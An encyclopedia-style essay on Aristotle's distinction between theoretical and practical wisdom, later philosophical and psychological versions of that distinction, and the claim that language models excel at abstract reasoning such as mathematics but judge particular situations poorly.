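# Theoretical and Practical Wisdom in AI Systems That Reason About Abstractions

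## What Aristotle meant by theoretical and practical wisdom

Theoretical wisdom (sophia) and practical wisdom (phronesis) are the two main excellences of thought in the ethics of Aristotle, the fourth-century BC Greek philosopher. Someone with theoretical wisdom understands the most general truths about the world and the reasons for them. Someone with practical wisdom judges well what to do. Aristotle named people who he thought had theoretical wisdom but lacked practical wisdom. Writers now apply the distinction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models do very well on mathematics and general knowledge, but many writers say they judge particular situations badly.

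Aristotle's main account of theoretical and practical wisdom is in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which is also part of his other treatise on ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, scholars widely assume that the *Nicomachean Ethics* is the later and improved treatise. Some translators render phronesis as "prudence" rather than "practical wisdom", and sophia as "philosophical wisdom" rather than "theoretical wisdom".

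### Five ways of having the truth

Aristotle divides the reasoning part of the soul (his word for all of a living thing's capacities) in two. A person uses one part to think about things that could not be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle, and the other to think about things that could be otherwise, including anything he or she might do. Aristotle argues that objects so different in kind require different faculties. He adds that nobody deliberates about what cannot change. There is no point in weighing up whether the angles of a triangle should add up to two right angles.

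Both parts of the rational soul aim at truth, and the virtue of each is the condition in which it best reaches truth. Theoretical thinking only has to reach truth to be good, but in the *Nicomachean Ethics* a good decision about what to do requires that the reasoning be true, that the desire be right, and that the person pursue the very thing the reasoning picks out.

Book 6 then lists five states by which the soul has truth: craft (techne), systematic knowledge (episteme), practical wisdom, theoretical wisdom and insight (nous). Aristotle leaves out opinion and supposition because they can be false. All five states therefore reach the truth by definition, so nobody can have systematic knowledge of something untrue.

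Systematic knowledge is the ability to demonstrate, which means to prove a conclusion from starting points that one already knows. It concerns necessary truths and can be taught. Older translations call it "science", which is too narrow, since Aristotle includes mathematics, logic and music theory as well as physics. He also requires that the person know the starting points better than the conclusion. A student who has memorised a theorem without understanding what it follows from would have systematic knowledge of it only "incidentally".

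Craft is the reasoned ability to make things, and Aristotle's example is architecture. A house may or may not come to exist, depending on the builder, whereas plants and animals grow by nature and have their origin in themselves.

Nobody can prove the starting points of proof. In *Book 6*, Aristotle works out by elimination which state grasps them. Systematic knowledge cannot, because whatever it covers can be demonstrated. Craft and practical wisdom deal with things that could be otherwise, so he rules them out too. Theoretical wisdom includes demonstrations, so it cannot consist simply in grasping what has none. Only insight remains. We learn from this argument what insight must do, but very little about how anyone does it. Aristotle says a few pages earlier that induction, the step from cases to a universal, supplies the starting points, but he does not explain there how induction and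 insight are related.

### Theoretical wisdom

Greeks of Aristotle's time used the word *sophia* for mastery of a craft, as when they called the sculptor Phidias wise for his skill at carving stone. But they also called some people wise in general, and Aristotle starts from this second use. He reasons that wisdom in general must be the most finished form of knowledge, so a wise person must know what follows from the first principles and also grasp the truth of the principles themselves. In Book 6, he therefore defines theoretical wisdom as insight into the highest objects combined with systematic knowledge of them.

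Aristotle uses the phrase "highest objects" to exclude politics and practical wisdom. He argues that what is healthy or good differs for people and fish, while what is straight is the same for both. If knowledge of one's own good counted as theoretical wisdom, there would be a different wisdom for every species, just as there is no single art of medicine for all living things. He thinks it makes no difference if humans are the best of the animals, because the universe contains things far more divine than humans, most obviously the heavenly bodies. Walker (2013), in *Rehabilitating Theoretical Wisdom*, describes theoretical wisdom as a virtue for comprehending the ultimate explanations of things, and reads it as covering theology, metaphysics and at least some of natural science and mathematics.

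Aristotle's examples are Thales, the earliest philosopher in his history of the subject, who held that everything comes from water, and Anaxagoras, who held that reason is the cause of order in nature. People said that such men had theoretical wisdom but not practical wisdom, because they could see that the men did not know what was to their own advantage. The things these men knew were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless". Aristotle explains that they were useless because the men did not seek human goods.

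The example shows that a person can have one kind of wisdom without the other, but not that having one makes the other harder to acquire. Aristotle retells a story in which Thales, mocked for his poverty, foresaw a large olive harvest from the stars. During the winter he cheaply hired all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, and when the crop came in he rented them out at whatever price he chose. The story was meant to show that philosophers could easily be rich if they wanted to be. Aristotle suspected that people attached it to Thales because he was known for his wisdom.

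### Practical wisdom

Aristotle again begins with the people who have a reputation for practical wisdom. His model in *Book 6* is the Athenian statesman Pericles, along with others who are good at running households or cities. They can see what is good for themselves and for people in general. They deliberate well about what makes a whole life go well, not just about one part of it, such as how to get strong. Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a reasoned and true disposition to act with regard to human goods. Elsewhere in the book he stresses that these goods must be attainable by action.

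For Aristotle, practical wisdom cannot be systematic knowledge, since actions could always be otherwise and allow no demonstration. It is harder to distinguish from craft, which also deals with changeable things. His main reason for separating the two is that making has a goal beyond itself, as building aims at a house, while acting well is its own goal. He supports the distinction by comparing mistakes. A craftsman who errs on purpose is better at the craft than one who cannot help it, but in matters of practical wisdom the person who errs on purpose is worse.

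Aristotle also notices that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgment about what to do, but not their beliefs about triangles. Someone corrupted in this way no longer sees the goal that should guide their choices. Practical wisdom therefore depends on character in a way that geometry does not. He does accept a looser use of the term, and reports that people call even some animals practically wise if they show foresight about their own lives.

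Aristotle says in *Book 6* that practical wisdom deals with universals and must also recognize particulars, because action always concerns particulars. In the best-known example from the discussion, one person knows that white meat is digestible and healthy but does not know which meats are white, while another knows only that chicken is healthy. The second person is more likely to produce health.

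The argument in this example has two premises, that white meat is healthy and that chicken is white meat. The first person knows the general premise but doesn't know which meats are white. The second knows the conclusion, that chicken is healthy, but may not know why. Aristotle calls such experienced people "more practical" than others who know, which is a weaker claim than calling them practically wise. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy can't use that knowledge to choose a meal when there is no chicken. Practical wisdom requires both premises, and deliberation can go wrong through a mistake about either.

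"Chicken" is still a general word. To act, somebody has to see that the thing on this plate is chicken, and they cannot get this from a further rule. In *Book 6*, Aristotle compares this last step to perception, specifically the kind by which we see that the figure in front of us is a triangle. He also says that experience gives older people "an eye", and that we should attend to what they say even when they cannot prove it.

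Aristotle describes deliberation as rational inquiry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues against reading practical wisdom as a hunch. On this interpretation, the good person "sees" what to do in the sense that their reasoning succeeds in finding what is best in each situation. Aristotle's advice to trust unproved sayings fits this reading a little awkwardly, though a person can have good reasons without being able to set them out as a proof. The entry's claims about rules are better supported. Aristotle thinks that no book of rules, however long, could settle every practical question, and he thinks the same of medicine and navigation. He does accept some rules without exceptions, such as those against murder and theft.

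In Book 6, Aristotle defines cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. He thinks it deserves praise when the goal is noble but amounts to ruthlessness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character because, in his view, wickedness deceives people about which goals are worth having.

### Which comes first

The chicken example suggests that knowledge of particulars can be useful before anyone has the theory. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle extends this idea to explain how human knowledge grows. All animals have sensation, and in some of them sensation produces memory. In humans, many memories of the same thing add up to experience, and craft arises when many notions gained from experience produce one universal judgment about a class of cases.

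Aristotle uses medicine to illustrate the difference between experience and craft. A person with experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias when he had a certain illness, and that it helped Socrates and many others individually. A person with the craft knows that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness, such as bilious people with a burning fever, so this knowledge also covers patients the doctor has never met.

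Aristotle thinks that, in action, a person with experience does better than someone who has theory without experience. This is because a doctor cures an individual, such as Callias or Socrates, and cures "man" only incidentally, since that individual happens to be a man. A doctor who knows the universal but does not recognize the individual under it will often fail to cure.

Yet Aristotle calls the person with the craft wiser, because people of experience know only that a thing is so, while those with the craft know why and can therefore teach it. He compares manual workers who act from habit to fire, which burns without knowing what it does. He ranks the theoretical sciences above craft, and the knowledge of first causes highest. He finds the same order in history. People first invented the arts that serve necessity and recreation, and turned to sciences with no practical use only where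 they had leisure. He says mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had time for it.

A claim in the same work shows why applying universal knowledge to particular cases matters. Aristotle says the wisest person knows all things as far as possible without knowing each in detail, since whoever has universal knowledge knows "in a sense" all the instances under it. In that sense, someone who has heard that white meat is healthy knows that chicken is healthy, but this doesn't help him choose what to eat unless he also knows that chicken is white meat.

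In these passages, practical wisdom requires good deliberation and good character as well as experience. Aristotle thinks both kinds of wisdom come late in life and grow out of experience with particular cases. A person reaches practical wisdom by seeing enough cases to judge new ones well. Theoretical wisdom requires moving from those cases to causes that are hard to know because they are farthest from the senses. Mathematics is the exception in *Book 6*, since the young can master it before they have the experience that philosophy or practical wisdom requires.

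### Which ranks higher

Aristotle ranks theoretical wisdom above practical wisdom in worth. The argument about fish and heavenly bodies was meant to show that its objects are better than human affairs. In the *Metaphysics*, he similarly says that all the other sciences are more necessary than the knowledge of first causes, but none is better.

Aristotle himself raises an objection in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Practical wisdom gives orders about how to live, presumably including how much time to spend on study, so the inferior virtue seems to rule the superior one. He answers with another comparison to medicine. A doctor gives orders for the sake of health, not to health itself. In the same way, a person uses practical wisdom to make theoretical wisdom possible, without ruling over it. To say otherwise, he remarks, would be like saying that politics rules the gods because it regulates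 everything in the city, including religion.

Aristotle also has to explain what theoretical wisdom is good for if it is "useless". He says it produces happiness as health produces health, so a person who has and exercises it is already, to that extent, living well. In the tenth and last book he goes further and argues that the happiest life is the philosopher's, and that the life of politics is happy in a secondary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of his reasons. Contemplation resembles the activity of a god and needs fewer resources than public life. Practical virtue is also largely a remedy for bad situations that nobody should wish for, such as wars that require courage.

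Scholars still disagree about how far Aristotle meant the claim that contemplation is complete flourishing, a dispute Walker describes as long-standing. Some readers have taken the tenth book to permit acting unethically to gain more time for contemplation. The encyclopedia's reading is more plausible because it keeps the tenth book consistent with the earlier ones. On this reading, even a philosopher with theoretical wisdom needs practical wisdom and the ethical virtues, and must still work out what is just and how to spend money.

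### Language models and agents

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first tune those numbers by having the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust the model toward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. They also train it on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, such as a sum, a formal proof or a program that has to pass its tests. Each correct answer produces a checkable reward, a signal that makes the steps behind it more likely next time. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It takes many steps on its own toward a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next.

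## Later versions of the distinction

### Kant on applying rules

Aristotle thought that deliberation ends in something like perception of the particular case. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant later argued that no rule could replace that step, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), his book on what human reason can and cannot know. Kant treats the understanding as the capacity for rules, and judgment as a further capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* gives his definition of judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule.

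Suppose a doctor knows the rule that patients with bacterial pneumonia need an antibiotic. To use it, she has to decide whether the patient in front of her has bacterial pneumonia. A textbook can offer a second rule, such as that a high fever together with a certain kind of shadow on the X-ray indicates the disease. But then she has to decide whether this shadow is of that kind, and a third rule about shadows would leave her with the same problem. To treat anyone, she must at some point apply a rule without a further rule for applying it. Judgment is the ability to do that. Kant himself makes the point about logic, which he says cannot teach people in general how to apply rules, since it could only do so by giving them another rule.

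Kant concludes that people can practise judgment but nobody can teach it. A school can teach a pupil other people's rules, but the pupil has to supply the ability to use them. His examples are a doctor, a judge and a statesman who know many fine rules of medicine, law or politics well enough to teach them thoroughly, but still stumble in using them. They may lack natural judgment, so that they understand the universal but cannot tell whether a particular case belongs under it, or they may not have had enough training through examples and real work. In a footnote, Kant says that a lack of judgment is what people properly call stupidity, that it has no cure, and that very learned people often show it.

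He thinks examples sharpen judgment but also do some harm. An example seldom fits its rule exactly, and people who rely on examples can end up using rules as formulas without understanding the principle.

Kant concludes more from the regress than it establishes. It shows that anyone who uses rules must apply some of them without consulting another, but not that this ability is inborn, and his own remarks about examples suggest that training supplies a good part of it. The argument also does not separate practical matters from theoretical ones, since a mathematician too has to see that a problem falls under a certain theorem.

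A machine that was strong in abstraction and weak in judgment would be like Kant's doctor, who can state and explain the rules of medicine but often picks the wrong one for a patient. The regress is a serious problem for a program whose engineers try to write out every rule in advance. It is less clear what follows for a language model, because it learns from examples. It could have acquired judgment that way, or only the formulas that Kant worried about. But a model with no judgment in Kant's sense could hardly do well at mathematics, so any weakness would have to lie in particular kinds of case.

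In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant later extended judgment to cases where someone has only the particular and must find a universal for it. A machine might sort patients correctly under textbook diagnoses and still be unable to handle a patient with a new condition.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against the common view that acting intelligently means first thinking of a truth about what to do and then acting on it. On this view, a cook would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. Ryle argued that this cannot be right in general, because thinking about truths can also be done intelligently or stupidly. People have to pick out the few truths relevant to the job. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that act would need another before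 it, and nobody could ever begin.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is so. In a 1945 lecture he imagined a good chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly. He lacks a skill that more maxims won't give him. Ryle thought skill required more than reliable performance. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks, but a skilled person also corrects mistakes and adjusts to new circumstances.

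Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered him in *Knowing How* (2001). They reconstructed the regress from two premises:

- Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
- Whenever people use their knowledge that something is so, they contemplate a proposition (a claim that can be true or false).

If knowing how were a kind of knowing that, doing anything would require contemplating a proposition. Contemplating is also doing something, so it would require contemplating another proposition, and so on without end.

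Stanley and Williamson replied that the regress never starts, because no single sense of "doing something" makes both premises true. People digest food without knowing how to, so the first premise holds only for things they do on purpose. But people often use what they know without contemplating anything on purpose, as when someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door simply turns it.

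Stanley and Williamson hold that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. One objection is that a beginner can watch a cyclist, hear that *that* is a way to ride, believe it, and still fall off. They answer that the beginner knows the fact, but not under a "practical mode of presentation", the way of knowing it that guides action. They also hold that people can know how to do something without being able to do it. In their example, a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

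Their reply weakens Ryle's regress argument, but the practical mode of presentation restores much of the distinction he wanted, because nobody acquires it just by hearing the fact. Philosophers still disagree. Tsai, in *Wisdom*, defends a modified version of Ryle's view, in which knowing how combines a practical skill with an intellectual one. He accepts that knowledge of truths contributes to skilled action, but he regards it as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

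Ryle's chess pupil is a good model for a machine that knows the maxims of negotiation but negotiates badly. Ryle would say that it lacks a skill. Stanley and Williamson would say that it lacks a piece of knowledge, or has it only in the way the beginner knows about the bicycle. All three would test the machine by watching it negotiate, because reciting the maxims is not enough on either view. But they would interpret some failures differently. If the pianist still knows how to play, an agent that fails because it lacks a tool may still know how to do the task.

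Ryle's distinction also differs from Aristotle's, because Ryle regarded theorising as one practice among others, which people can do well or badly. Finding a proof therefore takes knowing how, just as calming an angry customer does. By this standard, a model that finds new proofs has a skill as well as a store of truths. Its weakness would be that in other areas it has the maxims but lacks the skill to apply them.

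If judgment is a skill, it should improve with practice, but practice helps most when learners find out about their mistakes. Tsai discusses an objection that people get enough feedback to improve at skills but not at wisdom. A chess player learns who won, while someone who tells a friend an unwelcome truth may never learn whether silence would have been better. Tsai thinks the argument for this objection is less sound than it appears, and people do seem to learn something from such cases. Even so, the difference in feedback is one reason to expect training with checkable rewards to improve a machine's proofs more than its advice.

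### Academic and practical intelligence

In 1985 the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg tried to measure the difference between people who are good at school problems and people who are good at their work. *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* contrasts academic problems with those of ordinary life. In an academic problem, someone else has stated the question and supplied the information, and there is usually one right answer. In ordinary life people often have to notice that there is a problem, find the information themselves and choose among several acceptable solutions. Wagner and Sternberg thought that success with such problems depends on tacit knowledge, by which they meant useful knowledge that people pick up on the job and that is seldom stated or taught.

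Their tests described a situation at work and listed possible responses. In one, the reader is a second-year assistant professor of psychology who has published two unrelated articles and has no research area of her own. The reader rates several possible next steps from one to seven. In later versions, people scored better the closer their ratings came to the average ratings of experts in the field.

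Scores tended to rise with experience and correlated moderately with signs of success, such as managers' salaries and how often other researchers cited a psychologist's work. Among undergraduates, scores had almost no correlation with verbal reasoning. In a later study, Wagner and Sternberg gave the test for managers to 45 people on a leadership course. Scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with ratings of how well these managers handled simulated business problems, compared with about 0.4 for IQ.

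Sternberg and his colleagues went further in *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life* (2000), claiming that practical intelligence is a general ability, separate from academic intelligence, and that it predicts success at least as well. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson attacked this claim in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). Psychologists had long known that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern they call the general factor, and that such scores predict job performance. Gottfredson argued that Sternberg's group had ignored evidence against their theory and reported their own results selectively. Their studies of tacit knowledge were few, usually poorly documented, and limited to five occupations. She argued that such studies could not reveal a second ability as general as academic intelligence, whatever their results.

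Another weakness of the comparison with IQ among managers is that people on a leadership course have mostly passed through years of selection. Their IQs probably vary less than those of the general population, which would limit how much IQ can predict within this group.

Sternberg replied in the same journal that Gottfredson had judged a large research programme by one part of it. He pointed to other evidence for his theory, including teaching experiments and studies in different cultures. That evidence may support the broader theory, but it doesn't show that practical intelligence is general, which is the gap she had identified. To show this, researchers would have to find that people with tacit knowledge in one line of work tend to have it in unrelated ones. In 1987 Wagner had found a correlation of about 0.6 between scores on the tests for management and academic psychology, but his subjects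 were undergraduates, who had little experience of either career. Gottfredson's criticism therefore succeeds against the claim about a general ability, though it is compatible with the more modest idea that people learn things at work that an IQ test doesn't measure.

If Sternberg is right, a machine with only academic intelligence lacks a general ability and should do badly at most kinds of practical problems. Gottfredson's view is that there may be no such ability, in which case the machine would lack knowledge about particular jobs, which more experience or better records could supply. The tacit-knowledge tests are a poor way to find out who is right because they describe a situation in writing and list the possible responses, so the machine never has to identify the problem itself.

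The tests also use career success as their standard, so they measure something closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to practical wisdom. Sternberg's later theory of wisdom uses a different standard. *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a theory of how people apply tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person has to balance their own interests against other people's and wider ones. A machine with all the tacit knowledge of a successful manager could therefore still lack wisdom in this sense if it used that knowledge only to get ahead.

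### One wisdom or two

Philosophers disagree about whether Aristotle was right to recognise two kinds of wisdom. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, thinks he was. Whitcomb imagines two people, A and B, who know equally well how to live. A also has all the best non-practical knowledge, whether that is physics, metaphysics or something else, and B has little or none of it. Whitcomb judges that A is wiser. Yet he doesn't find B more foolish than A, even though foolishness is in some sense the absence of wisdom. He explains this by saying that "foolish" makes us think of practical wisdom, in which A and B are equal, while "wiser" makes us think of theoretical wisdom.

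For Whitcomb, practical wisdom is knowing how to live well, which includes knowing what to aim at and how to get it. Theoretical wisdom is deep understanding of a field. Someone with this wisdom in chemistry knows the basic structures and laws, and can use them to explain particular reactions in a laboratory. Whitcomb drops Aristotle's requirement of insight into first principles, because he thinks a physicist can be theoretically wise through empirical knowledge.

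Baehr (2012), in *Two Types of Wisdom*, also separates practical from theoretical wisdom, but he rejects several accounts of the difference and offers a more complicated one. In a later manuscript, he gives a general definition of being wise about a field. The person must know what is basic in the field, understand how everything else relates to it, be competent at applying this understanding to new or particular questions, and be disposed to respond appropriately to the answers.

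By Whitcomb's and Baehr's definitions, a machine that could state the laws of chemistry but not apply them to a new reaction would lack theoretical wisdom about chemistry. A machine with theoretical but not practical wisdom would have to apply its knowledge well within the sciences and make mistakes only about how to live.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, Swartwood and Tiberius suggest as a starting point that theoretical wisdom is understanding how things are, and practical wisdom is understanding how things ought to be. Their example is a scientist who understands the origin of the universe and its laws, and can even reliably predict how people behave. This scientist might still be foolish or vicious and have little grasp of what matters in a human life. Similarly, a system trained to predict text could forecast what most people would call wrong. By this distinction, that would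 be knowledge about people and not yet an understanding of what is wrong.

Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, denies that theoretical wisdom exists as a separate kind. He has three arguments, which he directs at both Whitcomb and Baehr:

- When people name someone wise, they name moral and spiritual figures such as Gandhi, Confucius and Socrates. They don't name Einstein or Stephen Hawking, whom they list as intelligent. If wisdom about physics were on a par with wisdom about living, the examples should be more mixed.
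- It sounds odd to call someone wise with respect to mathematics or logic, though not with respect to gardening or picking stocks. Grimm thinks that wisdom is for fields with a lack of certainty about what is important or how to achieve it. Where people can settle questions by formula, they need intelligence or insight.
- People readily say that someone is a wise stock analyst but not really wise. This would make no sense if there were only wisdom about one field or another.

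None of these arguments is decisive. The lists of names that Grimm cites come from North Americans, and Greeks of Aristotle's time did call Thales wise. Mathematicians also face uncertainty about which problems and definitions are worth pursuing, so by Grimm's test there could be wisdom in mathematical research. And a defender of two kinds of wisdom can reply that "really wise" just means "wise about living".

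Grimm proposes instead that "wise" works like "healthy". "Healthy" primarily describes bodies, and people call soup healthy because it contributes to bodily health. In his view, "wise" primarily means knowing how to live well, and other uses extend the word to fields that resemble living, above all because people in them must discern what matters more and what matters less. Grimm answers Whitcomb's example by arguing that deep understanding of the world is part of what makes a life go well, so A may be wiser than B because A has more of what is good in life. Walker connects the two wisdoms differently, arguing that a philosophical understanding of human nature and the human good helps people develop practical wisdom. If Grimm is right, a machine that excels at mathematics without knowing how to live well has intelligence and perhaps insight, but no wisdom.

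According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), there is a consensus that wise people know, understand or have good beliefs about how to live well. The dispute is over whether they must also do well in valuable academic subjects. Sharon Ryan holds that they must, because otherwise too many people would count as wise. She requires only justified beliefs, so ancient thinkers whose science was false can still qualify. Shane Ryan replies that a stricter standard for knowledge about living would exclude enough people without an academic requirement. He also points out that people with no modern education could have been wise, and denies that knowing a bit more chemistry makes anyone wiser. The chemistry point doesn't fully answer Whitcomb's original case, in which one of two people has all of the best theoretical knowledge and the other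 has almost none.

The encyclopedia also lists some compromises. Grimm allows that academic knowledge may count toward wisdom when it helps someone to live well. Shane Ryan adds that a wise person must, in all but a few cases, believe what it is appropriate to believe and otherwise suspend belief. That condition would exclude a machine that gave good advice about life but often confidently stated falsehoods about history or medicine.

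Philosophers also disagree about whether a wise person must act wisely. Whitcomb describes a sage whose medication leaves him so depressed that he no longer wants to live well, although he can still tell visitors how to. Whitcomb thinks the sage remains wise. Grimm considers a close connection between thought and action characteristic of wisdom, but is unsure whether anyone could have the necessary knowledge and fail to act on it. A chatbot that gave excellent advice but behaved badly as an agent would be a little like the sage. It would have practical wisdom under Whitcomb's definition if it really knew how to live well, but not under Aristotle's.

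How much a wise person must know about particulars is also unsettled. Knowing how to open a blocked airway can save a life in an emergency, but it seems odd to say that it makes someone wiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the view that wisdom concerns only general matters, though it notes that wise people could then give only limited advice. On this view, a machine that gave sound general advice but misread the person asking for it could count as wise. The entry cites Aristotle's remark about deliberating for a whole life rather than one part of it, but this gives the view little support, because he also says that practical wisdom must include recognizing particulars.

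## The view that language models reverse the human pattern

According to the reversal claim, language models are strong at abstraction and weak at situated judgment, while people are usually the reverse. Situated judgment means seeing what matters in an actual situation and choosing a fitting action. It is the part of practical wisdom that researchers can test in a machine. Most people could not follow a proof in number theory, but they can tell when a guest wants to go home. Kant's learned doctor, who can teach medicine but makes mistakes when applying it to his patients, is unusual among people.

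The reversal claim has four parts: models are good at abstract reasoning and bad at judging situations, while most people are bad at abstract reasoning and good at judging situations. All four must be true. If models were excellent at mathematics and only good at judging situations, their abilities would be uneven but not reversed. If most people also judged situations badly, models would only share a common human weakness. Many authors who seem to accept the reversal claim argue only for the two parts about models.

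### Moravec's paradox

The idea behind the claim predates language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is so recent that selection has hardly had time to improve it. On this explanation, mathematics seems hard because people are bad at it, and an engineer may need only modest machinery to do better. People find it easy to see a cup because they are unaware of how much work their brains do.

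Moravec's paradox gives the reversal claim some support, since Aristotle compared the last step of deliberation to perception. But Moravec was writing about seeing and walking, and a language model can work from someone else's description of a scene. If it judges the described scene badly, the cause is not difficulty with seeing. Moravec's explanation might extend to social judgment, because primates have lived in groups for tens of millions of years. It explains less about judgment in medicine or business, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

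### Three senses of reversal

In its simplest sense, "reversal" concerns which ability is common and which is rare. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that many people see pure mathematics as very difficult, while nearly everyone handles ordinary social situations well enough to get by. A better measure for models is the share of people a given model outperforms, since a few companies build the leading models and run many identical copies, which makes it uninformative to count how many models have an ability. According to the reversal claim, a model outperforms nearly everyone on abstract problems but less than half of people in situated judgment.

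"Reversal" could also refer to the order in which abilities develop. Years before they learn algebra, small children learn that a sister will look for her toy where she left it, even if someone has moved it without her knowing. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of research on language models' mistakes, report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, struggled with tasks of this kind. Yet GPT-4 could already pass many university-level exams. Models from 2024 solved many of the standard tests, but small changes to the wording could still make them fail.

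Aristotle thought that people too can master mathematics before they have practical wisdom. A model that became good at mathematics early and at judgment late would therefore follow the order he described. Whether models reverse the human order depends on whether one compares them with a four-year-old's grasp of other minds or with an experienced adult's judgment.

The direction of learning could also be reversed. In Aristotle's account, people move from particular things to general truths. A language model starts from text in which people have already stated the general truths, and it receives a new case as a description that it has to connect with them. However, the text is also an enormous collection of particular sentences. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on whether language models can devise business strategies, describes how a model comes to treat differently worded sentences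 as equivalent because people use them in similar ways. The model is then learning from cases, but the cases are sentences about things like dogs and steaks rather than the things themselves, so the direction is reversed only for the things that the sentences describe.

A model could show one of these reversals without the others. For example, it might learn everything from cases and still outperform far more people at mathematics than at judgment. For someone seeking advice, the most useful comparison is the share of people the model outperforms at each, because they need to know how good the adviser is and can usually ignore how it learned.

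### Authors who come close to the claim

John Ganz wrote in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, in September 2026 that AI may have craft but "can't really possess phronesis" and so cannot deliberate about human goods. He thinks judgment deals with particular cases for which nobody can give the rule in advance, and he compares it to taste. Designers associate elegance with simplicity, but someone who applies simplicity as a procedure may easily produce something barren.

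Ganz does not claim a full reversal, because he writes about craft, which is not theoretical wisdom. By craft he means following fixed procedures, which is even narrower than Aristotle's sense of the word. He also repeats Aristotle's remark that young people can excel at mathematics but lack practical wisdom. If that is right, the machine resembles a gifted young person, and its pattern is a familiar human one.

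Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, give a more concrete example. A student uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and draws on evidence from around the world, but the strategy would almost certainly fail because of unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust, which the student has overlooked. Turekian et al. think AI increasingly excels at information and analysis, while humans "remain responsible for" expertise and judgment.

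That phrase is ambiguous, since a person can be responsible for a decision that a machine would have made better. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the weakness but isn't evidence for it. The authors also don't think judgment comes easily to people. They say junior staff acquire it slowly by doing analysis, hearing from experienced colleagues and watching how decisions turn out. A machine that is good at analysis and poor at judgment would then be like a capable new employee.

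Before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, Berberich and Diepold (2018) used terms closer to Aristotle's own in *The Virtuous Machine*. They wrote that AI systems could lead a theoretical life, for instance by analysing scientific data, but would need practical wisdom and morality to lead a practical one. Analysing data requires much less than understanding first principles, and they did not claim that people have the opposite strengths. They also thought machines could acquire practical wisdom by learning from experience what programmers could not write down as rules.

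Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a "child genius" who still needs wisdom from its human parents. AI's imbalance is again an extreme version of a human pattern, since child geniuses also have more talent than experience.

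The closest statement of this view is in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a newsletter article from November 2026. It raises the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. This would reverse which ability is common, since many people can plan a wedding and almost nobody can solve those problems. But the article also raises the opposite possibility, that AI is close to superintelligence.

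### The evidence from mathematics

Language models have improved quickly at solving the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this a misinterpretation. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing research that Bloom had missed. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

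OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published in September, addressed a harder problem. It presented a proof that the standard equations for fluids can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct, though they had learned little from its 166 pages. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied.

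On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an internal model had produced them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant enough. That is fewer than one group for every ten problems, but if the results hold up, it would still be an extraordinary output for any human mathematician.

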